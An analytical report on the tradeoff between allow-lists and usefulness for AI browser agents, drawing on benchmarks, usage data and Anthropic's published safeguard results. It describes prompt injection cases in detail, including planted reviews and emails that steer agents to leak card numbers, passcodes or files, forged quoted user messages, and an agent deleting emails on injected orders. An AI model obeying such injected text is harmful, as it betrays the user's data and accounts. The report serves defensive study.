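# The tradeoff between allow-listing and open-world usefulness for autonomous agents

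## What an allow-list does and how attacks on agents work

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a person's behalf by clicking, typing, running code or calling software tools. An allow-list names the websites, tools or network addresses that the agent may use and blocks everything else. Companies and browser makers use allow-lists because text on a web page can hijack an agent, and a hijacked agent can do less damage if it can reach only a few places. But the list also blocks useful sites that nobody thought to include, such as those of a small shop or a local clinic. How much protection a list provides, relative to the work it prevents, depends on what it restricts and how the attack works.

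### From a request to an action

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack et al., 2025) defines agents as assistants that pursue a user's goal by planning and taking several steps in real-world environments. An agent decides what to do, acts, observes the result and then decides what to do next, while a chatbot only exchanges text with its user. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib), a post by the browser company Brave, contrasts a request to summarise a page about London flights with a command to book a flight for next Friday.

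*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a browser agent works. Software around the language model captures the state of the current tab, for example a screenshot and the page's underlying structure, and passes it to the model. The model picks the next action from a short list (click, scroll, navigate) and supplies the details, such as which button to press. The software performs the action, captures the new state and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. Because the agent works inside the user's logged-in sessions, it can do almost anything on those sites that the user could do.

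Agents are vulnerable because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content that an agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Willison coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

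Early injections were blunt, such as a line in a Wikipedia article addressed to visiting AI agents. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that these work less often on newer models, and that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on office staff. One 2025 example, an email posing as a follow-up on restructuring plans, worked in half of the test runs. Filters have trouble with such messages because detecting them means detecting a lie. OpenAI concludes that designers should also limit the damage an agent can do after an attack succeeds. An allow-list is one way to do that, because it still applies when the model believes the hostile text.

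*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) illustrates how far this protection goes. Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from a shopping site, which requires opening product pages and reading reviews. Eve, the attacker, has posted a review that instructs the agent to reply to it with the user's credit card details. A variant would direct the agent to open a page on Eve's own server, with the card number in the web address. In both versions, the agent captures the review with the rest of the page, the model treats the instruction as part of the task, and the agent's next action carries it out.

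If an allow-list confines the agent to the shop's site, the variant fails because the browser can't connect to Eve's server to send the card number. The original attack still works because the review and the reply form are both on the shop's site, where Eve can read the reply like any other visitor.

Researchers have shown the same pattern on real sites. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* describes an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. A Reddit comment led the browser's agent to fetch a one-time passcode from the user's Gmail and reveal it in the comment box. Many users would want both Reddit and Gmail on their allow-list, and such a list would not have prevented this attack.

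### What each kind of list blocks

A deny-list instead blocks the entries it names and permits everything else. The agent keeps access to nearly everything, but whoever maintains the list must know a hostile address in advance to block it, and Eve can register a new one in minutes. Blocking a single action is even weaker. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

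Lists can also name different kinds of things, such as network addresses or tools. Amazon looks like one site to a user but uses several network addresses, and the sample policy that Meng and colleagues wrote for it has separate entries for image servers and an advertising system. A list of network addresses has to include such entries or the page may not load properly, but each entry is another place data could go. A list of tools names functions such as "read email" or "send money". This works reasonably well when each tool has a definite meaning, but a browser agent's tools don't have one, because the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands.

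According to Willison, data theft through an agent requires three conditions at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (exfiltration). An allow-list that removes any one of these conditions prevents the theft.

| What the allow-list names | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Remains on every listed site where the user has an account | Shrinks, but reviews, comments and emails on listed sites remain | Narrows to the listed sites |
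| Network addresses | Remains | Remains wherever a listed address carries other people's text | Narrows to the listed addresses |
| Tools | Disappears if no permitted tool can read it | Disappears if no permitted tool fetches outside text | Disappears if no permitted tool can send or post |

Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove without making the system far less useful. But an allow-list removes it only if attackers cannot receive data at any permitted address, whether by opening an account there or by registering the domain after it expires. Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, restricted outgoing traffic to certain domains, including Anthropic's own developer interface. The security firm PromptArmor wrote an injection that included an attacker's access key for that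 interface, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. In another case Willison describes, the business software company Salesforce still permitted images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data in their server logs.

The three conditions apply only to theft. Eve may instead want Alice's agent to reset a password or buy the wrong thing, which doesn't require an outgoing channel. The broader principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its current task needs. Alice's agent needs to read reviews, fill a cart and pay, but not to reply to reviews or open the account settings. A list of sites is too coarse to make this distinction, because it allows either the whole shop or none of it.

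Least privilege does not prevent an attack that needs only the permissions the user's task requires. A fake review that praises one bow tie above the others needs no permissions beyond those required for what Alice asked, and Villa and Tan leave that problem to the site's moderators. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested agents that work through tools and found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's.

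### Three measures on the same tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark, a standard set of tests, and later studies have largely kept its definitions. It pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a stranger. Three figures come out of it:

- The task completion rate is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes correctly when there is no attack.
- Completion under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task correctly and does nothing harmful along the way.
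- The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The first figure has a different denominator from the other two. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, but it pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The office environment's 40 tasks and 6 goals therefore make 240 attacked runs, and all four environments together make 629.

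Attack success is the least stable of the three because it depends on what counts as success. *AgentDojo* counts an attack only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a looser count that includes failed attempts, such as a call to the right tool with incomplete details, and Villa and Tan count any interaction with the malicious content, even a single click. The attacker's effort matters at least as much, so a low figure means little without a description of the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most fixed, prewritten attacks let through up to 50% once the attacker could adapt to them.

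A low attack success rate also doesn't show that a defence is usable, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent learns what to do next only as it goes along. One defence, CaMeL, fixes the agent's whole plan before the agent reads any outside content. With all four models reported in the main results, it kept attack success at 0%, but the agent also completed 0% of the tasks. Limiting the agent to a list of tools chosen at the start of each task did little better. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, this cut attack success from 37.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut task completion without an attack from 53.3% to 8.3%.

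The same kind of tool list had looked excellent on AgentDojo, where attack success was 7.5% and task completion was high. The results differ because AgentDojo's tasks rarely require the agent to change its plan partway through (only 6 of 97 do, by Li and colleagues' count), so a list drawn up in advance seldom leaves out a tool the agent needs. Attack success and completion have to be measured on the same tasks, because combining the attack figure from one benchmark with the completion figure from the other would describe a defence that does not exist.

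The completion rate under attack shows a drawback of some defences that the other two figures can miss. With PromptGuard2, a filter that looks for injections, GPT-4o completed 60.0% of tasks when there were no attacks, slightly more than without the filter. Under attack it completed only 20.8%, compared with 55.5% with no defence, because the filter discards the whole of any tool output it flags as suspicious, including the information the user needed.

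The effect can also go the other way. Villa and Tan's defence, which restricts what an agent may see and do within a page, lowered task completion by 3.3 points (from 29.9% to 26.6%) when there was no attack and raised it by 18.5 points (from 4.5% to 23.0%) when there was one. It therefore increases the total number of completed tasks only if more than about 15% of runs meet an attack. Li and colleagues describe real injections as sparse, so the main reason to use such a defence is the harm it prevents.

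Giving up usefulness for security is harder to justify with newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of a set of fixed attacks with no defence. Adding a filter reduced the success rate of those attacks to 0%, but task completion fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. An attacker who adapted to the filter still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

### What tests on fixed sites leave out

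Most of these experiments take place in very few environments or sites, a limitation that matters a great deal for allow-lists. AgentDojo has four simulated environments and AgentDyn has three. WASP, a benchmark for attacks on browser agents, covers two sites, according to *Heads of Security* (2026). WebArena, where Villa and Tan ran most of their tests, hosts four web applications.

Researchers have good reasons to test agents on private copies of websites. Live sites change, and *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly half the original tasks in Mind2Web, a benchmark built from real sites, were out of date within two years. Researchers can also plant a hostile review in a private copy of a shop without endangering customers. But if an allow-list names every site in the benchmark, no task leads off the list, so the list leaves the completion rate unchanged. This result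 follows from the design of the test and doesn't show how often real users need a site that the list omits.

Wider benchmarks exist. *CAP* (2026) covers 108 live websites, though its scores will drift as those sites change. Results from a few sites do not carry over well to many. According to Yuan and colleagues, the browser agent Browser Use had reported scores of about 90% on a benchmark of 15 live sites and 30% on one of 136. Stricter grading by humans probably explains part of that gap.

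A benchmark confined to allow-listed sites can overstate the share of users' tasks that an agent completes. Let *c* be the agent's completion rate on listed sites and *s* the share of real tasks that it can do entirely on those sites. It completes none of the others, so its overall completion rate is *s* × *c*. Suppose *c* is 60% and *s* is 64%, the share of agent requests that Yang and colleagues found on Comet's 16 most-used environments. The agent then completes about 38% of what its users ask (0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384), but would score 60% on the benchmark.

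How much of that shortfall the list causes depends on how an unrestricted agent would do on the remaining 36% of tasks. If it is as capable on unfamiliar sites as on familiar ones, it completes 60% of tasks overall, and the list lowers the completion rate by about 22 percentage points. If it completes only 30% of tasks on unfamiliar sites, it completes about 49% overall, and the list lowers the rate by 11 points. The effect of an allow-list therefore depends on how often real tasks require sites that aren't on the list and how well the agent performs on those sites, and a benchmark with a handful of fixed sites measures neither.

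## Which sites Comet users send their agent to

Usage records give a rough idea of how often people send an agent to a site that a short allow-list would leave out. Yang and colleagues, of Harvard and Perplexity, studied users of the Comet browser from its launch on 9 July 2025 until 22 October. To find out where people sent the agent, they classified all the agent requests made by a random sample of 100,000 agent users.

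### How the study counts requests and sites

A request counts only if the agent controlled the browser or acted in an outside application, such as an email client or a calendar. Web searches and code execution on their own don't count, because they change nothing outside the chat. Yang and colleagues also removed the sample requests that Comet shows to new users and the rare requests that triggered more than one browser-control or application call.

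Each remaining request has one "environment", the website where the agent worked. This matches how the agent worked at the time, when it operated on a single site per request. A version that could handle several tabs began rolling out to users on 23 October, the day after the data ends.

Yang and colleagues treat all email services as one environment and all messengers as another, so their 16 largest environments include more than 16 domains. This matters to a company that writes one list for all its users. Gmail receives 70% of the requests about managing email, but the five largest mail sites together receive only 85%, and the rest are spread over smaller providers. A personal list needs only the one or two providers that person uses.

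### What a short list covers

Google's document apps account for 12.0% of all requests, email for 11.2%, LinkedIn for 9.4%, YouTube for 7.0% and Amazon for 3.5%. Together, these five environments make up 43%. The next 11, which include Instagram, Google Maps, GitHub and the course platform Coursera, bring the total to 64%.

Longer lists bring diminishing returns. Each environment after the sixteenth gets at most 1% of requests, so a list of the top sixteen would need at least 17 more entries to cover 80% of requests and at least 27 more to cover 90%. The real numbers are probably much higher, because the shares keep falling down the ranking.

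A list of the top 16 would therefore block more than a third of requests, and it would block far more for some kinds of task than for others. The table shows how many requests of each kind go to the five largest sites for that kind. The last column multiplies the remainder by the kind's share of all requests, to show how much work would be blocked if only those five sites were allowed for that kind.

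| Kind of task | Share of all requests | Covered by its top five sites | Left out, as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music and podcasts | 1.7% | 97% | under 0.1% |
| Films, TV and videos | 3.2% | 97% | 0.1% |
| Professional networking | 3.6% | 96% | 0.2% |
| Shopping for goods | 8.9% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Courses | 12.9% | 61% | 5.0% |
| Research | 7.9% | 39% | 4.8% |
| Project management | 1.9% | 37% | 1.2% |
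| Shopping for services | 1.0% | 35% | 0.7% |
| Account management | 7.4% | 28% | 5.3% |

Requests to shop for services or manage projects are spread across many sites, but they are rare, so they make up few of the requests that a short allowlist would block. Most of the blocked requests would involve account management, courses, research and shopping for goods. Account management is spread out because people have accounts on many different sites. Of these requests, 58% change settings or a profile, and 31% register or log in. A hijacked agent could do serious damage in such tasks, so some users might be content to have them blocked.

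Based on the same figures, an agent limited to the five largest sites for each kind of task could do an estimated 63% of all requests across the study's 25 kinds of task. That is almost the same coverage as the fixed list of 16 sites, with access to only five at a time. However, the software would have to identify the kind of task correctly, and Yang and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels 83% of the time.

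These figures all describe a single list shared by every user. A personal list of the same length would probably cover more of its owner's requests, since a student needs only one course platform, not three. It would still fail whenever the owner wanted something from a new site.

The data are also inconsistent. In each of the 15 occupational groups that Yang and colleagues report, the group's five largest environments account for between 21% and 31% of requests. This is hard to reconcile with 43% for the five largest overall, unless people outside those groups behave very differently. The 43% is probably right, because the breakdown by personal, professional and educational use agrees with the overall figures. If the occupational figures are correct instead, a short list covers considerably less than these estimates suggest.

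### Who the users were

Comet's early users were not typical of the public. People who had access before the general release on 2 October were about a third of users but made about two-thirds of agent requests. In Perplexity's November 2025 survey, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older with a full-time job in the technology industry. Yang and colleagues also left out enterprise customers, so the data contain little about companies' internal systems, even though 30% of the requests were for professional purposes.

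It isn't clear whether a broader public would use more sites or fewer. The data may understate demand for unfamiliar sites, because people tend to stop sending an agent to places where it fails. They therefore reflect both what users wanted and what the 2025 agent could do. The data also count every request equally, although saving an hour on an obscure government form may be worth more to the user than playing a song on Spotify.

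### Tasks that need several sites

The study records only one site per request, though many tasks need more, and this is its most important limitation for designing an allow-list. In one of Yang and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a cheap late-night flight from Boston to San Diego for a conference but doesn't give the dates. The agent first looks up the conference dates and then searches for flights. An allow-list that contained the flight site but no source for the dates would have stopped the agent at the first step.

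If each site a task needs has a 64% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, the list covers 41% of tasks that need two sites (0.64 × 0.64) and 26% of tasks that need three. The 41% and 26% are illustrations rather than measurements, and they are probably too low, because a task's sites tend to be either all listed or all missing. For example, copying figures from an email into a spreadsheet requires two very common sites, while comparing small hotels requires several uncommon ones.

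Tasks that span several sites do come up in ordinary browsing. For *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, 248 people in the US and UK labelled 2,380 stretches of their own Chrome history. The finished benchmark has 200 tasks that run across several sites, such as comparing products between shops or planning a trip. It was built to collect long tasks, so it doesn't show what share of browsing they make up.

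Newer agents also do more work per request. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) examined Computer, a later Perplexity agent that can browse, write code and use outside services, between February and May 2026. In 10,000 sessions in which it took actions, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session. It used connectors (links to outside services) in 8% of sessions, with an average of 15 calls in each of those. Some of these calls will have gone to the same service, so the figure is not a count of sites. But a task with more steps has more points where a missing allow-list entry can stop it.

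### Strangers' text on the most used sites

The most popular sites are also full of text written by strangers. Anyone can send an email, share a Google document, message a LinkedIn member, comment on a YouTube video or review a product on Amazon. Instagram, the messengers, Google Maps, X, GitHub and Facebook also carry text from strangers. These 11 environments account for 56 of the 64 percentage points that the list of 16 covers, so without them the list would cover about 8% of requests.

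So the allow-list that keeps most of the agent's usefulness also leaves much of its exposure to prompt injection. It blocks pages that an attacker has built from scratch, but email alone meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

The 56 points are an upper limit on exposure, because an agent asked to tidy up a user's own spreadsheet may never read text written by a stranger. Exposure is harder to avoid in email, because 49% of requests there involve searching or filtering messages and 23% involve summarising or analysing them.

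Yang and colleagues also recorded what people wanted the agent to do on each site, and these figures suggest that restricting actions may block fewer requests than restricting sites. Only 10% of email requests involve sending a message, and about 10% of flight requests and 6% of lodging requests involve a booking. An agent that could read and draft emails but not send them could still handle about 90% of email requests, while an allow-list that excluded email would block all of them.

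Banning only sending would preserve less of the agent's usefulness for other tasks. For example, 31% of professional networking requests involve sending a message or an invitation to connect. The ban also wouldn't make email safe, because the agent could still delete messages, which many users want it to do, and could leak data by opening a web address that contains the data.

### Developers' choice of tools

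Evidence from developers supports the same conclusion. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, analyzes tools rather than websites. Stein collected 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024 to February 2026, from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

Stein separates narrow tools, which work with one service, from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or computer, or run any code. General-purpose tools make up only 14% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the period. Tools that can act as well as read accounted for 94% of the downloads of general-purpose tools.

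This weakens allow-lists that name tools, because they work best when each tool has a definite meaning. As Stein points out, a browser tool can fetch a necessary file or malware.

The rise from 41% to 50% is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Download figures were available for only about a fifth of the servers, and a download shows that someone installed a tool, not that an agent used it. Software and IT tools account for 90% of downloads, so the trend mainly concerns developers. A language model classified tools as general-purpose or not, and human experts agreed with its classifications 72% of the time.

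### What changed in 2026

Comet is no longer a good stand-in for agents in general. HUMAN Security, a company that detects automated traffic on its customers' websites, attributed 48% of the agent traffic it saw in April 2026 to Comet, and 41% in August. By October, Comet's share was 3.6%, while Meta's Muse sent 59% of agent requests, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). These are shares of a changing total, so the number of people using Comet may have fallen much less.

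Shopping sites received 46% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed in August, and 85% of October's requests went to product and search pages. In the Comet study, shopping made up only 10% of requests. Part of the gap comes from the method, because HUMAN Security sees only its own customers' sites and can't observe what an agent does in someone's inbox. It also counts web traffic, and one shopping request from a user can load many pages. These figures therefore can't replace the 64%, but if shopping has become more common, a short allow-list may now cover less of what users ask for, because shopping for goods is one of the tasks more widely spread across sites.

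Agents are also spreading beyond the browser. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Codex does much of its work in files and on the command line, where a ranking of popular websites is little help in writing an allow-list.

Microsoft Clarity, a tool that website owners use to analyse their visitors, recorded agent sessions on 230,511 websites, which gives a sense of how many sites agents may need. Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, calculates that the published percentages imply about 1.2 million sessions, or roughly five per site. The average doesn't show how many sessions went to the busiest few sites, but even an allow-list of a thousand sites would leave out more than 99% of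 the sites in the data.

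## Claude for Chrome and browsing without a fixed site list

Most sites on a short allow-list carry text written by strangers, so an agent needs some resistance to hostile text even if it can visit only those sites. The case for leaving the web open is that an agent that can safely read a stranger's email in Gmail can probably read a small hotel's website safely too, so a list would block useful work for little extra protection. Better resistance also protects the user on every site, including the popular ones a list would permit.

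Anthropic's browser agent comes close to this design. The company introduced it in August 2025 as Claude for Chrome, in a trial with 1,000 subscribers, and later renamed it Claude in Chrome. The agent works through the user's existing logins. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* recommends it for internal dashboards, older systems and suppliers' portals that have no direct connection to Claude, none of which would be on a general list of popular sites.

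### How the safeguards work

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) describes a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email looks like a supplier's enquiry but includes instructions, in white text the user can't see, for the agent to forward messages containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. Several safeguards could stop the theft.

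The model itself may refuse to follow injected instructions. During training, Anthropic shows it simulated web content containing injections and rewards it for recognising them and not complying. The attacks come from a library that Anthropic fills from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic adds any new attack that works against a current model.

Detectors that Anthropic calls probes also scan whatever the agent reads. If a probe finds a likely injection in an email, Claude still receives the email, along with a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. This keeps the useful part of the email, which a filter such as PromptGuard2 would discard, but it leaves the decision to a model that the email may already have fooled.

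Another classifier compares what Claude is about to do, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, with the user's original request. If the user asked Claude to draft replies, for example, the classifier should block it from forwarding confidential messages. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step.

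How often the user has to approve something depends on the mode:

- In manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that names the sites it will use, and it needs further approval to go anywhere else. This amounts to an allow-list for one task, which the agent writes and the user approves.
- In automatic mode, Claude works without asking about each step, and the classifier checks its actions. AI Toolbox's *Claude for Chrome* (2026) reports that this became the default on 26 August 2026, with the product's general release.
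- In the third mode, Claude skips approvals, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Users can also give Claude standing permission for a site. Even then, it must ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting another service access to an account. Limiting prompts to such actions reduces how many a user sees, and people who see too many tend to approve them without reading them.

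Anthropic uses a deny-list to block Claude from sites with adult or pirated content, though *Use Claude in Chrome safely* acknowledges that the list probably misses some. During the 2025 trial, Anthropic also blocked financial services sites, but Claude now asks for permission before opening them.

Anthropic restricts actions more tightly than sites. Claude may not make purchases, create accounts, trade shares or permanently delete files and messages, even if the user permits it. These bans probably block far less work than a short site list would. In the Comet data, for example, registering and logging in together made up about 2% of requests, and only some of those would have created a new account. The agent can still compare products for a shopping task, but it can't complete the purchase.

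Anthropic doesn't specify whether software outside the model enforces these bans. This matters because a hijacked model can break a rule that exists only in its training or instructions.

### Attack success rates from 2025 to 2026

*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer gave instructions to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted them without asking. An allow-list that included the user's email site would not have prevented this.

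Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode, so the figures don't account for attentive users catching attacks at a confirmation prompt. The company also tested four browser-specific kinds of attack, including instructions in invisible form fields and tab titles. The new safeguards reduced these attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

Anthropic tested the November 2025 release against a more persistent attacker, an automated "Best-of-N" system that tries many variants of an attack until one works. The system combined techniques Anthropic already knew to be effective, adapted its attacks, and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With the improved safeguards in place, about 1% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic described this as a meaningful risk and noted that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems.

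By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against the company's newest models, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, even without the probes and classifiers. The test was no longer useful, so the company replaced it with stronger attacks from professional security testers.

| Test | Model | Before added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Model in the first trial | 23.6% | 11.2% |
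| November 2025, adaptive automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | – | about 1% |
| August 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5, with November 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026, attacks from professional testers | Fable 5 | – | 0.3% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how much these rates depend on the attacks used. In November 2025, the model and its safeguards let through about 1% of attacks. Nine months later, the same model with the best safeguards from November 2025 let through 16.7%. Anthropic changed some test settings in between, but the stronger attacks are probably the main reason for the increase. The 0% for Opus 5 may also rise as attacks get stronger.

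Anthropic's later models have at least kept the gains. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the document. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. With every safeguard on, the current success rate for attacks in Anthropic's browser tests is therefore between zero and a few in a thousand.

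The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios are a fair sample of those an attacker might use, and each counts as one independent trial, attacks with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still fail in all 129 at least one time in twenty.

The three announcements also give no task completion rates alongside the attack rates. A classifier that blocks more attacks may also block more legitimate actions, as the filter in *AutoDojo* did. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that the agent has become safer on the open web, but they don't show how useful it remains there with the safeguards in place.

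### What a small rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies the formula to some of Anthropic's rates. The lowest, 0.08%, is Anthropic's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.8 against combinations of known techniques.

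| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose a 1% average comes from ten environments, where attacks succeed 10% of the time in one and never in the other nine. An attacker who picks an environment at random and tries 100 times there has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because repeated attempts don't help in the other nine.

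Repeated attempts made attacks on an earlier model more likely to succeed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached that level by the eighth. Safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%, so persistence still helped attackers. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, which suggests that a rate measured in one setting does not reliably predict the rate in another.

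Injection attempts also vary in strength. An attacker can subscribe to the product, test attacks in private and publish only the version that works, so the first one a victim encounters may have been refined over a hundred tries. But most web pages contain no injection, and many injections are crude.

The risk to a user also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack. Suppose an agent opens 10,000 pages a year and one in a thousand is hostile. It then encounters ten attacks a year, and if each has a 0.3% chance of succeeding, the user has about a 3% chance of at least one successful attack. One person might accept that risk for an agent that can visit any site. A company with a million such users would expect about 30,000 of them to suffer a successful attack each year, possibly many at once, since an attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others.

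### Why a detector may lack the information it needs

Better detectors may not be able to close the remaining gap. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that whether an agent should act on a message often depends on facts outside the message. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should take the approval into account if it is real, but the same sentence is an attack if the sender invented it. A defence that ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones.

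Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base this on contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may be shared. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of them, for example by forging the user's consent.

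To test existing detectors, they generated 4,200 pairs of work emails. The two emails in each pair differed by only one clause. In one pair, the first email said that company rules had already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither used the usual wording of an injection, such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

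Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, then scored each version of the emails. AUROC measures how well those scores separate the versions. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Prompt Guard's was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

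This doesn't mean that Prompt Guard 2 misses 41% of attacks, because the emails that claimed authority were not all attacks. A user might really have given the permission, and the detectors couldn't check because they didn't see the user's instructions. The test therefore supports the argument about detectors that read only content, but it provides little evidence about Claude for Chrome's action classifier, which also considers what the user asked for.

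A second experiment poses a harder problem for trained resistance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to trick another copy of itself into sending a message when the user had asked only for a summary. The attacker knew the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), received feedback after each failure and had up to 15 attempts in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original, unimproved emails.

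Persistence explains only part of this, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted email thread, which the agent treated as the user's permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, including GPT-5.4 (63.3% of the time) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

The target in this experiment had an email tool but none of the probes or classifiers in Claude for Chrome, and any sent email counted as a success, even a harmless one. An action classifier could reasonably have flagged the email, since writing a summary doesn't involve sending one. It would have less reason to flag a refund if the user had asked the agent to process refund requests, because paying the refund would match the request. Confirming the approval would require asking the head of department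 or checking the company's records.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a formal argument. They consider two situations that look identical to the agent, one legitimate and one forged. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, *q*, in each. It carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *q*. Lowering one error raises the other by the same amount, and a more intelligent model can't avoid this tradeoff if it lacks the evidence to tell the two situations apart.

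The proof doesn't establish how often such pairs occur. An agent can resolve the ambiguity by verifying a signature, checking the company's records or asking the user, and every extra means of checking leaves fewer ambiguous cases. The paper's title therefore claims more than its theorem proves. The paper predicts that ambiguity will become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure this.

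### The developers' reply

Anthropic and OpenAI largely accept that injection will sometimes succeed. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that no browser agent is immune, and it still warns in its current safety guidance that a new kind of attack could lead to stolen data. Both companies argue that several imperfect layers of defence can make successful attacks rare and limit the harm. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious requests instead of relying on the worker's judgement alone.

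Layered safeguards work best when each catches attacks the others miss. In Anthropic's August 2026 tests, the November 2025 safeguards only reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 17.6% to 16.7%. For Opus 5, the newer probes and action classifier reduced it from 3.8% to zero. The action classifier probably contributed much of the improvement, because it checks something different from the model and the probes, but Anthropic doesn't separate its effect from that of the better probes.

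Clear limits from the user also help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, both rates fell to zero, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 65% to 12%. The agents usually completed the authorised task with or without this instruction. This favours requiring approval for specific actions over banning whole sites, at least where the user knows in advance which actions are sensitive.

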